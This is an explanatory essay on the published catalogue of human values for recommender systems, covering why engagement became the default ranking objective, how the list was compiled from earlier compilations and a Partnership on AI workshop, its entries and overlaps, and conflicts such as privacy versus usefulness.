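# Lists of human values for recommender systems: how they were made and what they leave out

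## What are value lists for recommender systems, and why were they made?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually without a search query. Recommenders choose posts for social media feeds, the next video on YouTube, songs on Spotify, stories in news apps and products in online stores. A value list for recommender systems is a list of things that their builders should protect or promote, such as well-being, autonomy, fairness, safety, diversity and civic discourse.

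Around 2022, several teams of researchers, company staff and civil-society experts drew up lists of human values for recommender systems. The best known came from a group with members at universities, non-profit organisations, the BBC and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. The preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, July 2022) lists 31 values. The journal version, published in June 2024, lists 32, grouped under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values.

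### How a recommender chooses

Most large recommenders work in four stages. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray worked out these stages in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives the same four.

The first stage is moderation, in which mostly automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for a lower position later. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might interest the user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates are largely new posts from those accounts; elsewhere, a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation often selects them. The ranking stage scores each candidate and sorts them by score,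 which is meant to reflect the value of showing that item to that user at that moment. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order by comparing items with one another, because scoring each item separately can fill the top of a feed with posts about a single political dispute. Instagram, for instance, has penalised successive posts by the same author in its Explore view.

Ranking is the stage that needs a stated objective. A newspaper editor can choose a front page on judgement without writing down what makes a story good, but ranking software sorts items by a number, so somebody has to decide what that number stands for. Moderation rules give little help with that decision because they allow most of the content that reaches the ranking stage.

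### Engagement as the default objective

Early designers asked people what they liked. GroupLens, a 1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Netflix used star ratings in much the same way. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a September 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product, and later to comments and watch time.

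Engagement is the usual name for such behaviour, which a platform records and tries to predict. Stray and colleagues define it more carefully as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can be weak, so a click is sometimes poor evidence that an item was worth showing. In most large recommenders, the ranking score is mainly a weighted combination of predictions about how likely the user is to click, comment, share and so on, and this is what people mean by "optimizing for engagement". Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. Companies also add other terms to the score, such as a penalty for items that look like low-quality news.

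Platforms rank by engagement partly for commercial reasons. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds* that more time on a platform brings more advertising revenue and more data for targeting advertisements. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences. But engagement also dominates recommendation at the BBC, which Partnership on AI classes among public-interest news organisations. However a system is funded, nobody is using it if nobody engages with it. Jonathan Stray, the catalogue's lead author, made a stronger defence in the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He said that ranking by engagement keeps users over the long term, and that someone who comes back to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. That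 is a fair point, though people also come back out of compulsive habit.

Clickbait was the first obvious failure. A system that treats clicks as proof of value rewards misleading headlines. A broader worry concerns content that almost breaks a platform's rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Facebook posts drew more engagement the closer they came to breaking the rules, wherever the company drew the line, and even when people said afterwards that they disliked them. He called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues disagree, arguing that recommenders shape engagement, partly by giving creators a reason to make posts that attract it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. If this is right, a poor objective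 worsens both the selection of existing posts and what people post next.

Behavioural data can still be useful. Writing a long comment or changing a setting usually takes more thought than sharing a link unread, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to give more weight to these considered actions. Platforms can also use signals other than engagement, such as survey answers or ratings by paid reviewers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. The participants saw "much unrealized potential" in these signals, but also serious technical barriers, including too little data. Engagement therefore remains among the most common objectives in the industry. Critics had shown that it was incomplete, but they had not yet said what should supplement or replace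 it.

### One problem at a time

Companies had been working on parts of that question for years. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, collected cases in which large companies changed their recommenders to serve some value, and found a common pattern. Designers notice a bad outcome and name it, find a way to detect it across huge numbers of items, and then adjust the recommender so that users see less of it, or more of it if it is desirable.

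To reduce clickbait, for example, Yahoo and Facebook introduced measures harder to game than clicks, such as dwell time (how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the feed). These simple measures could not capture even a fairly uncontroversial idea like clickbait, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers (programs that learn to sort items into categories) on examples that people had labelled.

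Other cases involved qualities that companies wanted to encourage. A few stars take most of the attention in Spotify's market, and Spotify counted a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Twitter worked on a measure of "healthy conversation", one version of which included shared attention and receptivity. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its recommenders to take account of "meaningful social interactions". These served as a proxy for well-being, meaning something easy to record that stands in for what one cares about. When the 2021 paper appeared, Facebook had published nothing on whether the change had affected anyone's well-being.

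Stray and colleagues thought that this approach had succeeded on various issues, but they called it fundamentally reactive. Companies often addressed a problem only after it was widespread, and each fix needed user research, new metrics and labelled data, which took months if not years. Fixing one problem could also cause another. For example, a company that switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction. The problems that received attention were those that designers and their social circles could see, which privileged the designers' own moral views.

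The last of these complaints makes the best case for a list. A catalogue compiled by outsiders as well as insiders at least prompts a team to think about values whose absence its own members had not noticed. The 2021 paper offered no such list, and expressly declined to catalogue the ethical issues or rank values against each other. It favoured better measures, a role for users in design, systems that learn values through interaction, and judgements that people make after reflection. Stray and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on that paper, both co-wrote the catalogue a year later.

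### What counts as a value, and whose values count

By 2022, people were discussing the ethics of recommender systems in several vocabularies that overlapped a good deal. Computer scientists wrote about alignment, which concerns whether a system does what its designers and users intend. Others wrote about fairness, well-being, ethics, human rights, or "integrity", the industry's word for finding and handling content that violates platform policies. Stray and colleagues did not try to reconcile these vocabularies and treated them all as being about values.

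The lists' definition of a value comes from value-sensitive design, a method begun in the 1990s for taking account of human values throughout the design of technology. It defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition is deliberately broad. It covers both privacy and entertainment, and it leaves open whether people are right to consider something important. The method combines conceptual, empirical and technical work. In the conceptual work, designers ask what a value means and who has a claim to it. In the empirical work, they study how people live and how a deployed system affects them. In the technical work, they examine how features of the system help or hinder the value.

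Value-sensitive design also supplied the word "stakeholder", which means anyone affected by a design choice. A recommender's stakeholders include users, the people who make the content, the platform itself, and people who have never opened the app. For example, a driving directions app that sends its users down a quiet street affects everyone who lives there. On this view, the design should take all stakeholders' values into account, and these values will often conflict. Musicians, for instance, want exposure, while listeners may prefer the songs they already know.

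### Why list values as well as harms?

Most public argument about recommenders concerns harms such as depression, addiction, misinformation and extremism. Stray and colleagues report in the 2022 preprint that people had asked them why they wrote about values instead. They concede that the difference is sometimes only in wording, because a harm can be described as a failure to respect a value. One reason they give for the wider frame comes from biomedical ethics, whose standard principles include doing good as well as avoiding harm, along with justice and respect for autonomy. A list of harms leaves out whatever good a recommender might do.

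Their other reason is that a ranking system needs an objective, so its builders need some idea of what is good to show. A news recommender should not promote false stories, but that rule does not determine which of the thousands of true stories to put first. After its 2020 workshop, Partnership on AI had drawn the same distinction between moderation, which deals with what should not appear, and the question of what people should see.

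This argument is sound, but it supports a list of values only for people who also think engagement is a poor measure of what is good. Maximizing engagement, with penalties for harmful content, is already a complete objective, and it is roughly what platforms use. Anyone who finds that objective acceptable doesn't need thirty-odd values. The case against engagement rests on the evidence about clickbait and borderline posts, and reasonable people can disagree about how bad those problems are.

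There are also good reasons to put harms first. Harms are more urgent. Most people would want a company to stop a feed from contributing to a teenager's depression before it worked on making other users slightly happier. Harms also seem easier to agree on, since people with different ideas of a good life can all object to a system that recommends self-harm videos. They can also be sorted into fairly concrete kinds. Moehring and colleagues group harms to individuals by whether they come from content, the way people use the product (loss of sleep, for example), contact with other people, or the misuse of personal information. They treat systemic harms separately, as widespread damage that is hard to reverse and destructive to important rights or institutions. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to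 assess each year the risks they pose to fundamental rights, public health, minors and elections, among other things, and to mitigate any harm they find.

The point about urgency is hard to dispute, but the point about agreement is weaker, because much of the agreement disappears once someone has to write a definition. Nearly everyone opposes hate speech and misinformation, yet the 2021 paper describes the precise definition of such categories as politically contested, and the 2024 version by Stray and colleagues adds that the people who label examples often disagree with one another. People also disagree over how to define fairness and diversity, so harms have at most a modest advantage in agreement. The 2024 version drops the passage on values and harms from its introduction, but it makes a similar criticism of the Digital Services Act, which it says covers only potential harms and generally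 leads to repairs after a company has built the system. *Better Feeds* itself gives some support to the catalogue's approach. After setting out the harms, Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms optimize for "long-term user value", meaning what people want for themselves on reflection, which is a positive objective whose contents someone has to spell out.

### A shared vocabulary and a menu

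The catalogue was meant first of all to provide a common language. It describes a large gap in terminology between the engineers who build recommenders and the people who make policy about them. Even a familiar word can mislead. To an engineer, "diversity" may mean not showing five similar videos in a row. To a scholar of journalism, it may mean exposure to opposing political views, and to a record label, airtime for lesser-known artists. With agreed definitions, people can at least tell which of these they are arguing about. The entries were meant to be more specific than "do good" but less specific than any particular metric.

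Stray and colleagues also wanted to help working designers. For each value, an appendix lists example indicators and example design changes that might promote it. Indicators are observable quantities, such as survey scores, that designers can treat as signs that the value is being served. The paper describes its survey of design techniques as "a menu of possibilities". For example, a team that wants to support connection between users can look up how others have measured it and what they have tried.

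The list leaves whoever uses it to decide which values to prioritize. The authors say they are not offering a general theory of how recommenders should serve human values, and they doubt that a complete list is possible. Their worked example, about a news service that wants more political diversity, begins after the company has decided to prioritize diversity. They describe how to make that decision fairly, taking all the stakeholders into account, as a major open problem.

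## How was the 2022 catalogue compiled?

Stray and colleagues collected values that other people had already listed and took the collection to a workshop of about 40 experts. They added the further values raised there, then merged and edited the result themselves. The July 2022 preprint and the 2024 journal article describe this procedure differently, and some of the differences affect how far readers can rely on the list.

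### Four existing compilations

Stray and colleagues first looked for earlier compilations of values, issues and risks, either for recommenders or for AI systems in general. They found four documents that were mainly compilations. They do not say where they searched or what they rejected, so nobody could repeat the search.

One of the four was *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and four co-authors, published by the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard. It surveys policy documents on AI ethics to find the principles they share. The catalogue's appendix cites it for liberty, privacy, safety, accessibility and accountability. The survey's definitions cover every kind of AI, so they may not fit a news feed closely. Safety, for instance, means that a system works reliably without harming living beings or the environment. Stray and colleagues therefore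 added a line from the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI, about systems that add to stress, anxiety or a sense of being harassed online.

Another source was a 2020 BBC white paper by Lianne Kerlin on psychological needs in a digital age, which reports a large user research project. Seven entries cite it, including connection, recognition and personal growth. Kerlin also co-wrote the catalogue.

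The other two came from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that publishes technical standards. IEEE 7010 (2020) is a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. According to Partnership on AI, it brings together hundreds of existing well-being metrics. It also advises companies to measure well-being before and after a product change, and to compare the difference with that in a control group that doesn't use the product. IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. The catalogue takes wording from it for control, privacy, transparency and environmental sustainability. The sustainability definition starts with respect for natural habitat but also includes maintainability, redundancy and simplicity, which are mostly engineering qualities.

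No entry in the appendix cites IEEE 7010, so its contribution is hard to trace. It may have influenced the choice of indicators, many of which are survey scales for well-being. Of the 31 entries, 15 cite at least one of the other three sources. The remaining 16 did not necessarily come from the workshop. Fairness is one of them, for example, but the survey of AI principles presumably included it. A citation shows where the authors found a usable definition, which may not be where they first came across the value.

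To correct for a narrow starting point, the team also added the philosopher Shannon Vallor's "techno-moral virtues", the feminist ethic of care, and African traditions that stress the bonds among people.

### The workshop

Partnership on AI has roughly 100 member organisations from universities, civil society, industry and the media. Stray and colleagues sent a broad invitation to people at these organisations to discuss values in recommender systems, and about 40 responded. At the workshop, they went through the initial list in small groups and discussed how each value applies to recommenders.

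In a survey before the workshop, 29 people stated an affiliation. Fourteen came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from academic institutions. The affiliations of about eleven other participants are missing. If they had all worked in industry, it would have been the largest group, with about 19 people. Almost all the participants were based in the United States, a bias that the authors acknowledge.

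The paper gives no date for the workshop. Partnership on AI had also gathered 40 people in September 2020 for the workshop behind *Beyond Engagement*, and they too supplied a reading list. The catalogue's workshop was probably a separate event, because its participants discussed a list that drew on an IEEE standard dated 2021. For the catalogue's workshop, both versions of the paper cite a November post by Leibowicz, Sehat and colleagues (2021), *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement, We Have to Know*. Three of the post's four authors also worked on the catalogue.

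The organisers asked each participant to suggest further literature, and they sent round a brief survey afterwards. The team then built a long list from four kinds of material:

- the initial list from the earlier compilations
- every value that came up in the transcripts of the discussions
- the values mentioned in the literature that participants had submitted
- anything mentioned in the survey after the workshop

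A value could get onto the long list if one person mentioned it once, and the published account describes no vote by which participants could remove it. This generous rule made the list less likely to miss something, but the list doesn't show how many people cared about each entry.

The 32 entries in the journal version include the societal values of progress, labour, tradition, environmental sustainability and duty. Stray and colleagues call these important values that arose in their research, but report that neither the workshop nor the literature had treated them as particularly relevant to online platforms. They kept all five because they thought some contexts might call for them. That is reasonable for a list of options, but it means a value's presence on the list is not evidence that the experts thought recommenders should pursue it.

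### From the long list to the final one

The authors merged and edited entries from the long list over several rounds of review to produce the final one. They describe this in a single sentence and don't say how long the long list was, what rules they used to combine entries, or what they dropped. They say the hardest part was finding definitions at a suitable level of detail for a wide set of vague and overlapping concepts.

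The names of the entries still show some of the merging. Fourteen of the 32 join two or three words, as in "Care, Compassion, Empathy" and "Agency, Autonomy, Efficacy". Some of these combinations are harmless, but others join values that can conflict. "Fairness, Equality, Equity" is a single entry, although people who want everyone treated alike often disagree with people who want extra help for those who start behind. Other closely related values have separate entries. Well-being, mental health and physical health have one each, and so do connection and community.

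These choices determined how many entries each theme has. Well-being has eleven and safety has one, but that doesn't mean well-being matters eleven times as much. A different team could have split safety into bullying, violence, disturbing content and physical danger, and combined several kinds of social connection into one entry. The sources probably also influenced the counts. Kerlin's research described people's psychological needs in fine detail, and six of the seven entries that cite it are under well-being. Statements of AI principles tend to use broader headings.

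The authors also listed means alongside ends. They point out that privacy, control, transparency and accountability seem to matter largely because they serve more basic principles, such as respect for autonomy and justice. Including only the basic principles would have made the list much shorter but less useful to designers, who can more easily see what to build for "transparency" than for "justice".

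The table of values in the journal version includes entertainment, but the appendix in the copy of the article that MIT hosts has 31 rows, none of them for entertainment. Entertainment therefore has no definition, indicator or example design, which is odd for a paper that concentrates on social media, news and entertainment streaming. Most likely, the authors added it to the table during revision and did not update the appendix.

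### Two accounts of one procedure

The journal received the paper in October 2022, three months after the preprint came out, and accepted it a year later. In between, the authors rewrote their description of the method.

| | July 2022 preprint | June 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Partnership on AI surveyed members with an interest in recommenders, about 40 people | The team sent a broad invitation to people at member organisations, and about 40 responded |
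| Before the workshop | Members rated the importance of each value for a type of recommender they had chosen | 29 people stated an affiliation in a survey; no mention of ratings |
| Authors' own additions | "A few more items by hand", to cover known issues such as polarization | No mention |
| After the workshop | The authors refined the list and definitions using the feedback | The authors added values from transcripts, submitted literature and a further survey, then merged entries |
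| Themes | Five | Six, with the addition of societal values |

The two accounts are compatible. Both include a survey before the workshop, and it was probably the same one, with the preprint reporting its questions about values and the article reporting its questions about affiliations. The article's account is better in most respects because it explains who took part, notes the American bias and shows where the additional values came from. The workshop serves mainly to refine an existing list and explore trade-offs in the preprint, while in the article it is also a source of new entries.

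But the revision also removed two things that a reader would want to know. One is that Stray and colleagues added items on their own judgement, which they openly acknowledged in the preprint. This was sensible, since a list for recommenders without polarization would have looked strange in 2022. Polarization now appears in the entry on tolerance and constructive discourse. Someone who reads only the 2024 article would think that every entry came from a document or a participant.

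Both accounts of the method also omit the results of the rating step. Members chose a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and then rated how important each value was for it. This was the only step in which participants judged how much a value matters, and the only one that distinguished between types of recommender. People would presumably rate accuracy higher for a news app than for a music service, but the final list is the same for both.

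The authors had decent reasons to be wary of the ratings. About 40 people took part, so if they had been split evenly across four types of recommender, ten people would have rated each value for each type. Ten self-selected experts cannot settle how much privacy matters on social media. Publishing the scores would also have encouraged readers to treat the catalogue as a ranking, which the authors say it is not. They may have dropped the ratings for this reason, though they give no explanation. Even so, readers would have learned more from a table of scores with a warning about the sample. They might have seen, for instance, whether participants agreed about anything.

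### What the method can support

Discussion among experts is a good way to find gaps and ambiguities. A journalist can object to how engineers use the word "diversity", and someone who works on disability can ask why nobody has mentioned captions. A group drawn from several sectors will catch more of these problems than a single product team, so this kind of workshop was a sensible choice for a project that set out to build a common vocabulary.

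The catalogue is much weaker evidence about what the people affected by recommenders want. Stray and colleagues describe their participants as "a specific set of stakeholders: experts in academia, civil society, and industry". That leaves out most of the catalogue's stakeholders, such as ordinary users, creators and people who never use the platform. An expert on adolescent health can report what teenagers need, perhaps better than many teenagers could, but she is still reporting on other people. The preprint lists ways to ask stakeholders directly, including user surveys, interviews and participatory design (in which the people affected help make design decisions). Ordinary users' views reached the catalogue mainly indirectly, through the BBC research and the literature. Stray and colleagues present their approach as a complement to research with users, which seems right.

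The compilers also checked the finished list against other work. It includes the values found in interview-style studies of recommender users, and it overlaps with several of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health, quality education and climate action. This is only weak evidence of good coverage, because a list of 32 broad entries would overlap with nearly any statement of what people want.

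Most of the paper's claims for the catalogue are modest, and the method is good enough to support those. The catalogue was meant to list some values that people had found relevant in various settings, not "a set of global, universally applicable values". The preprint's abstract describes the whole paper as "a set of highlights identified by our diverse author cohort".

The method does not support the stronger wording in one of the article's research questions, which asks which human values are "most relevant" to the design and operation of recommenders. To show that some values are more relevant than others, the team would have needed to compare them. Only the ratings did this, and the team did not use them in the published answer. The method also can't show that experts agree on the list, because forty people discussed a draft and a smaller group then wrote the final version.

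### The authors and their employers

Because the authors made the final decisions, who they were matters at least as much as who took part in the workshop. The 2024 article has 22 authors. Nine give university affiliations, three work at non-profit organisations, and eight work at companies (four at Meta, two at Spotify, and one each at Google and Adobe). The other two are at the BBC, which also runs recommenders. The company share was smaller in the preprint, where six of the 21 authors worked at companies. Chloe Bakalar of Meta joined later, and Spandana Singh moved to Meta from New America, a think tank.

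Companies publish little about how they build values into large recommenders, so Stray and colleagues relied heavily on their own experience at several platforms to describe the process. A list written entirely by outsiders might also have had fewer readers at the companies that could act on it.

The worry is that people are unlikely to write a list of values that condemns their employer's business. When discussing regulation, the authors write that the operators of recommenders know best what is worth measuring, but that letting them choose which metrics to disclose may create a conflict of interest. The same concern applies when operators' employees help to choose and define the values.

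The list itself shows no obvious sign of company influence. It includes privacy, accountability and mental health, and the suggested designs for mental health include screen-time limits and reminders to take a break, which could cost a platform advertising revenue. The authors also did not require that a value be easy to build. They included progress, for example, although they report knowing of no example design for it.

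Any influence would more likely show in the wording of the entries. The first indicator for usefulness is long-term user retention, which companies already track for commercial reasons. The entry on labour covers meaningful work and the harm of unemployment, and its example design recommends jobs users would want. It does not mention the moderators who review disturbing posts or the creators whose income depends on the ranking. An independent team might have written these entries the same way, and the authors do not say who drafted or objected to which parts. But people at Meta or Spotify would have had less reason than most to ask for a different entry on labour.

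## What does the 2022 catalogue contain?

The table lists the 32 entries in the journal version, each with a short paraphrase of its definition from Stray and colleagues' appendix. The preprint's table has all of them except entertainment. Both versions mention entertainment only in the discussion of well-being, as a short-term emotional experience that can contribute to it.

| Theme | Value | Meaning for a recommender |
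|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness | Help users find relevant items |
| | Control | Let users influence what they see and how the platform shares what they post |
| | Agency, Autonomy, Efficacy | Help users achieve their goals, and do not manipulate them for others' benefit |
| Well-being | Well-being | Show content that brings contentment and joy, now and in the long term |
| | Connection | Support social closeness between people |
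| | Physical Health | Provide accurate health information and encourage healthy behaviour |
| | Mental Health | Help users protect their mental health, and do not encourage unhealthy use |
| | Community, Belonging | Support groups whose members matter to one another |
| | Recognition, Acknowledgment | Give people ways to recognize a user's worth or contributions |
| | Self-expression, Authenticity | Let users express their identity and decide how to present it |
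| | Care, Compassion, Empathy | Reflect people's dependence on and responsibility for one another |
| | Self-actualization, Personal Growth | Help users reach their full potential |
| | Inspiration, Awe | Show content that inspires, motivates or guides |
| | Entertainment | No definition in the appendix |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy | Let users decide whether and how the platform collects and uses their data |
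| | Freedom of Expression | Do not stop users from stating opinions or unduly limit the reach of their posts |
| | Liberty | Let users explore information and seek their own good as they see it |
| | Fairness, Equality, Equity | Distribute benefits, harms and risks in a morally justifiable way |
| | Accessibility, Inclusiveness | Involve diverse people in design, and distribute benefits and harms justly |
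| | Transparency and Explainability | Give truthful, useful and understandable information about the system |
| | Accountability | Answer for decisions and allow others to evaluate them |
| Public discourse | Accuracy (Factuality) | Make accurate information available, and do not spread untrustworthy information |
| | Diversity | Offer a varied set of sources and cultural expressions |
| | Knowledge, Informativeness | Keep users informed about topics they care about or might care about |
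| | Civic Engagement | Help people contribute to the civic life of their communities |
| | Tolerance, Constructive Discourse | Give many political groups room to take part, without splitting society into camps |
| Safety | Safety, Security | Work reliably without causing harm, stress or a sense of harassment |
| Societal values | Progress | Support economic, social and cultural development |
| | Labour | Support meaningful and secure work |
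| | Tradition, History | Preserve heritage, customs and shared beliefs |
| | Environmental Sustainability | Respect the natural environment and reduce climate risks |
| | Duty | Support obligations that go beyond self-interest |

### The rows of the appendix

Each row of the appendix gives an interpretation of the value, an example indicator and an example design. The interpretation usually combines quotations from outside sources with a sentence or two about what platforms should do.

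Some rows come much closer to a working recommender than others. For inspiration, the interpretation is that platforms should show content that will "inspire, motivate, or guide" users. The indicator is a psychological scale that measures whether people feel inspired and want to act on it. The design is to "uprank content identified by Inspiration classifier", which is specific enough that an engineer with such a classifier would know roughly what to do.

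The row for care, compassion and empathy quotes work on the feminist ethic of care, mentions related ideas in Confucian and Buddhist traditions, and cites the Ubuntu idea that a person is "a person through others". The indicator is the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire with statements such as "I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes", and the design entry is "best practices in suicide prevention". The indicator and the design are only loosely related, since a platform could respond very well to users at risk of suicide without changing anyone's empathy score.

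The row for progress is even further from anything an engineer could build. Its interpretation comes from a United Nations covenant, which gives people the right to "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". Its indicator is the UN Human Development Index, which measures whole countries. The row has no example design.

Only about a third of the 31 rows suggest a change in what the recommender selects. Most of the others suggest a feature or a policy, such as LinkedIn's "Celebrate" button for recognition, captions for accessibility, and an appeals process for removed posts. The catalogue therefore covers values for the whole platform as much as for its ranking system. This is reasonable, because some values, such as accessibility, require more than changes to ranking.

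A few of the borrowed definitions fit badly. For example, the row for accuracy begins with a definition from guidance on trustworthy AI that concerns a system's ability to make correct judgements and predictions. A recommender that correctly predicted a user would click on a hoax would be accurate in this sense. The rest of the row is about whether the content is true, as most readers would expect.

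### Entries that are easy to confuse

Control means that users should be able to choose what content the recommender shows them and how much it personalizes, and should understand how it selects items. Agency concerns the rest of their lives. A woman who can stop football posts from appearing in her feed has some control over it. Even a feed with no settings can add to her agency if it leads her to a course that helps her get a better job.

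The appendix does not follow this distinction. One of its indicators for control is a scale with the statement "Other people usually control my life", which fits agency much better. The rows for control and agency also have the same example design, recommender controls.

Connection is about closeness between individuals, while community is about membership of a group. One scale for connection includes the statement "I have friends with whom I can share my joys and sorrows". The definition of community refers to a shared faith that members will meet one another's needs by staying together. Someone can have close friends but no community, or sing in a choir for years without confiding in anyone there. The indicators for the two values also overlap, since another scale for connection includes "Online, people make me feel like I belong".

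Liberty and freedom of expression are harder to separate. The catalogue describes liberty as mainly protecting people who are looking for information, and freedom of expression as protecting people who post it. But the row for freedom of expression also quotes a UN covenant under which everyone may "seek, receive and impart information", so the legal right already covers readers. Liberty adds the broader idea that people may pursue their own good in their own way. For an indicator of liberty, the catalogue refers to "similar mechanisms as Freedom of Expression". Self-expression, which is listed under well-being, concerns a person's identity more than their opinions, and its example designs include Snapchat filters.

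In public discourse, accuracy differs from informativeness, which means getting the right information to the right people at the right time. A feed full of true but trivial stories is accurate but not informative. Polarization, which comes under tolerance, is a hardening of political divisions across a whole population. Radicalization, which Stray and colleagues discuss under safety, by contrast affects a small number of people who break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence.

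Usefulness is one of the 32 values in the catalogue, which uses that word instead of "utility" to avoid confusion with the technical term in economics. A recommender is useful if it helps people find relevant things, including things they couldn't have searched for, such as news of an event they hadn't heard about. The definition in the appendix mentions only users, but the main text also counts usefulness to creators and to whoever runs the system.

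Utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers one outcome to another, for whatever reason. A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into a single number. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of outcome x for stakeholder i, the simplest such function adds them up:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

A designer would then look for the recommender policy with the highest expected W. A user's utility can depend on her privacy, on whether musicians get a fair share of attention, or on anything else she cares about. So utility could in principle account for every value in the catalogue, of which usefulness is only one.

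### Ends and means

The catalogue includes both ends and means to them. Stray and colleagues treat privacy, control, transparency, accountability, agency and accessibility largely as means to the higher principles of justice, beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Bioethicists often treat these principles as needing no further justification.

One way to tell an end from a means is to ask whether we would still want the thing if nothing came of it. Transparency does badly on this test, because few people would want a long explanation of a ranking formula that nobody could understand or act on. Privacy does better than the authors' grouping suggests, because many people would object to a stranger reading their diary even if the stranger forgot it the next day. This is compatible with the authors' claim that these values derive "much of their importance" from other principles.

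The catalogue lists ends and means together, without placing ends above means. Autonomy is one of the higher principles, but it shares an entry with agency, which the authors count as mainly a means. No entries are named justice or beneficence, and the closest are fairness and well-being. Some means also serve other means. For example, transparency helps outsiders hold a company accountable, and accountability matters partly because it makes unfair treatment easier to correct.

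The distinction matters in practice because a company can supply a means without achieving the end. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that had controls, even though the controls worked at random. Fake controls are good enough if control matters only because it makes people feel satisfied, but they are a deception if it matters because people should be able to direct what happens to them. Stray and colleagues warn in the main text that feeling in control and having control are different, but the catalogue's entry on control doesn't give a reason why control matters. A team using the entry needs to decide which reason it cares about before it can tell whether a new settings page has worked.

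### Is it a taxonomy?

Stray and colleagues describe the appendix as "one list of broadly important themes". They don't claim it is a strict taxonomy, in which every item belongs to exactly one class. But a table with headings looks like a classification, and people may well use it as one, so it is worth checking how well it would work.

Some entries overlap. Fairness means a morally justifiable distribution of benefits and harms, and half of the definition of accessibility and inclusiveness is a just distribution of the same things. Accountability includes "environmental responsibility", although environmental sustainability has its own entry. The appendix suggests screen-time limits for both well-being and mental health, and ways to donate to charity for both community and duty.

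Three of the themes, usefulness, well-being and safety, each contain an entry with the same name. The authors explain that the well-being entry means a person's subjective experience of life, while the theme is the umbrella term that policymakers use for health, relationships and much else. But the appendix's definition of the entry mixes the two senses, because it describes well-being as a construct that includes many of the other values on the list.

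The boundaries between themes are also loose. In the preprint, for example, Stray and colleagues mentioned civic engagement among the values with "more of a societal flavor", while the table in the journal version puts it under public discourse. Both versions present the main evidence about it in the discussion of well-being, citing an experiment in which messages on social media raised voter turnout by about 1%. Each of these placements is defensible. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper by another group on how to evaluate recommenders for all their stakeholders, sorts similar values into four themes and combines public discourse with safety.

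The list also isn't exhaustive, as the authors acknowledge. Someone who proposes a missing value could often fit it under well-being or usefulness, since both are very broad. That would make the list look complete without explaining what the new value means or how to support it.

Overlap between values is mostly harmless for a designer looking for ideas, who may find a useful scale under connection that she would have missed under community. It would be a serious problem for anyone who used the catalogue as a scorecard. If an auditor gave a platform one point for every value it supported, a screen-time limit could earn points for both well-being and mental health, while a filter that protected just as many people from threats might earn a single point for safety. The paper doesn't suggest scoring platforms this way, and the overlap is a good reason not to.

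### Three conflicts

Stray and colleagues say that many of the difficulties in building values into recommenders come from tensions between those values. They distinguish trade-offs between people, between kinds of stakeholder, and between values. Real cases often involve more than one of these.

The first example of conflicting values is freedom of expression and safety. If a platform lets people say whatever they like, others may feel threatened, so the conflict is largely between people. A recommender can show a post to fewer people instead of leaving it alone or deleting it. But this does not avoid the conflict, because under the entry on freedom of expression, platforms should also not "unduly suppress distribution". Whether limiting a post's reach is acceptable then depends on what "unduly" means. The appendix recommends moderating hate speech, being open about what the platform suppresses,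 and letting people appeal. A company could do all of this and still have to decide whether a particular angry post about a politician counts as a threat.

Privacy and usefulness can conflict even when only one person is involved. A platform might be able to infer from someone's behaviour that she has a particular disease. Respect for her privacy is a reason not to try, but early information might help her get treatment. Privacy here concerns what the system infers about a user, even if nobody else finds out. The paper distinguishes this sense from two others, in which a platform reveals someone's information directly, or its recommendations give other people clues about what she has viewed.

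The catalogue suggests that user control might reconcile the two values, since people who wanted such inferences could allow them and everyone else could refuse. This is probably the best answer for users who make a choice, but most will not. The catalogue itself reports that most recommender controls are never used by more than a few percent of users. The company still has to choose the default setting, which decides the matter for users who make no choice.

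The hardest case is a user who asks for dieting videos on a platform that can infer she has an eating disorder. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to go against her stated wish if research shows that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. They leave the question open.

The entries for control and liberty both give the platform a reason to show her the videos, while those for mental and physical health give it a reason not to. Privacy is a reason not to make the inference at all, and without that inference the platform would have no special reason to treat her differently from other users. Agency, which is about helping users achieve their goals, could support either side, because she may want to watch the videos tonight and also want to recover. Some people would say that hiding the videos serves the goal she cares about more. Others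 would reply that a video platform should not decide which of her goals are the real ones.

In practice, the platform will also sometimes infer the wrong thing from viewing habits, and it might then hide dieting videos from someone whose doctor had told her to lose weight.

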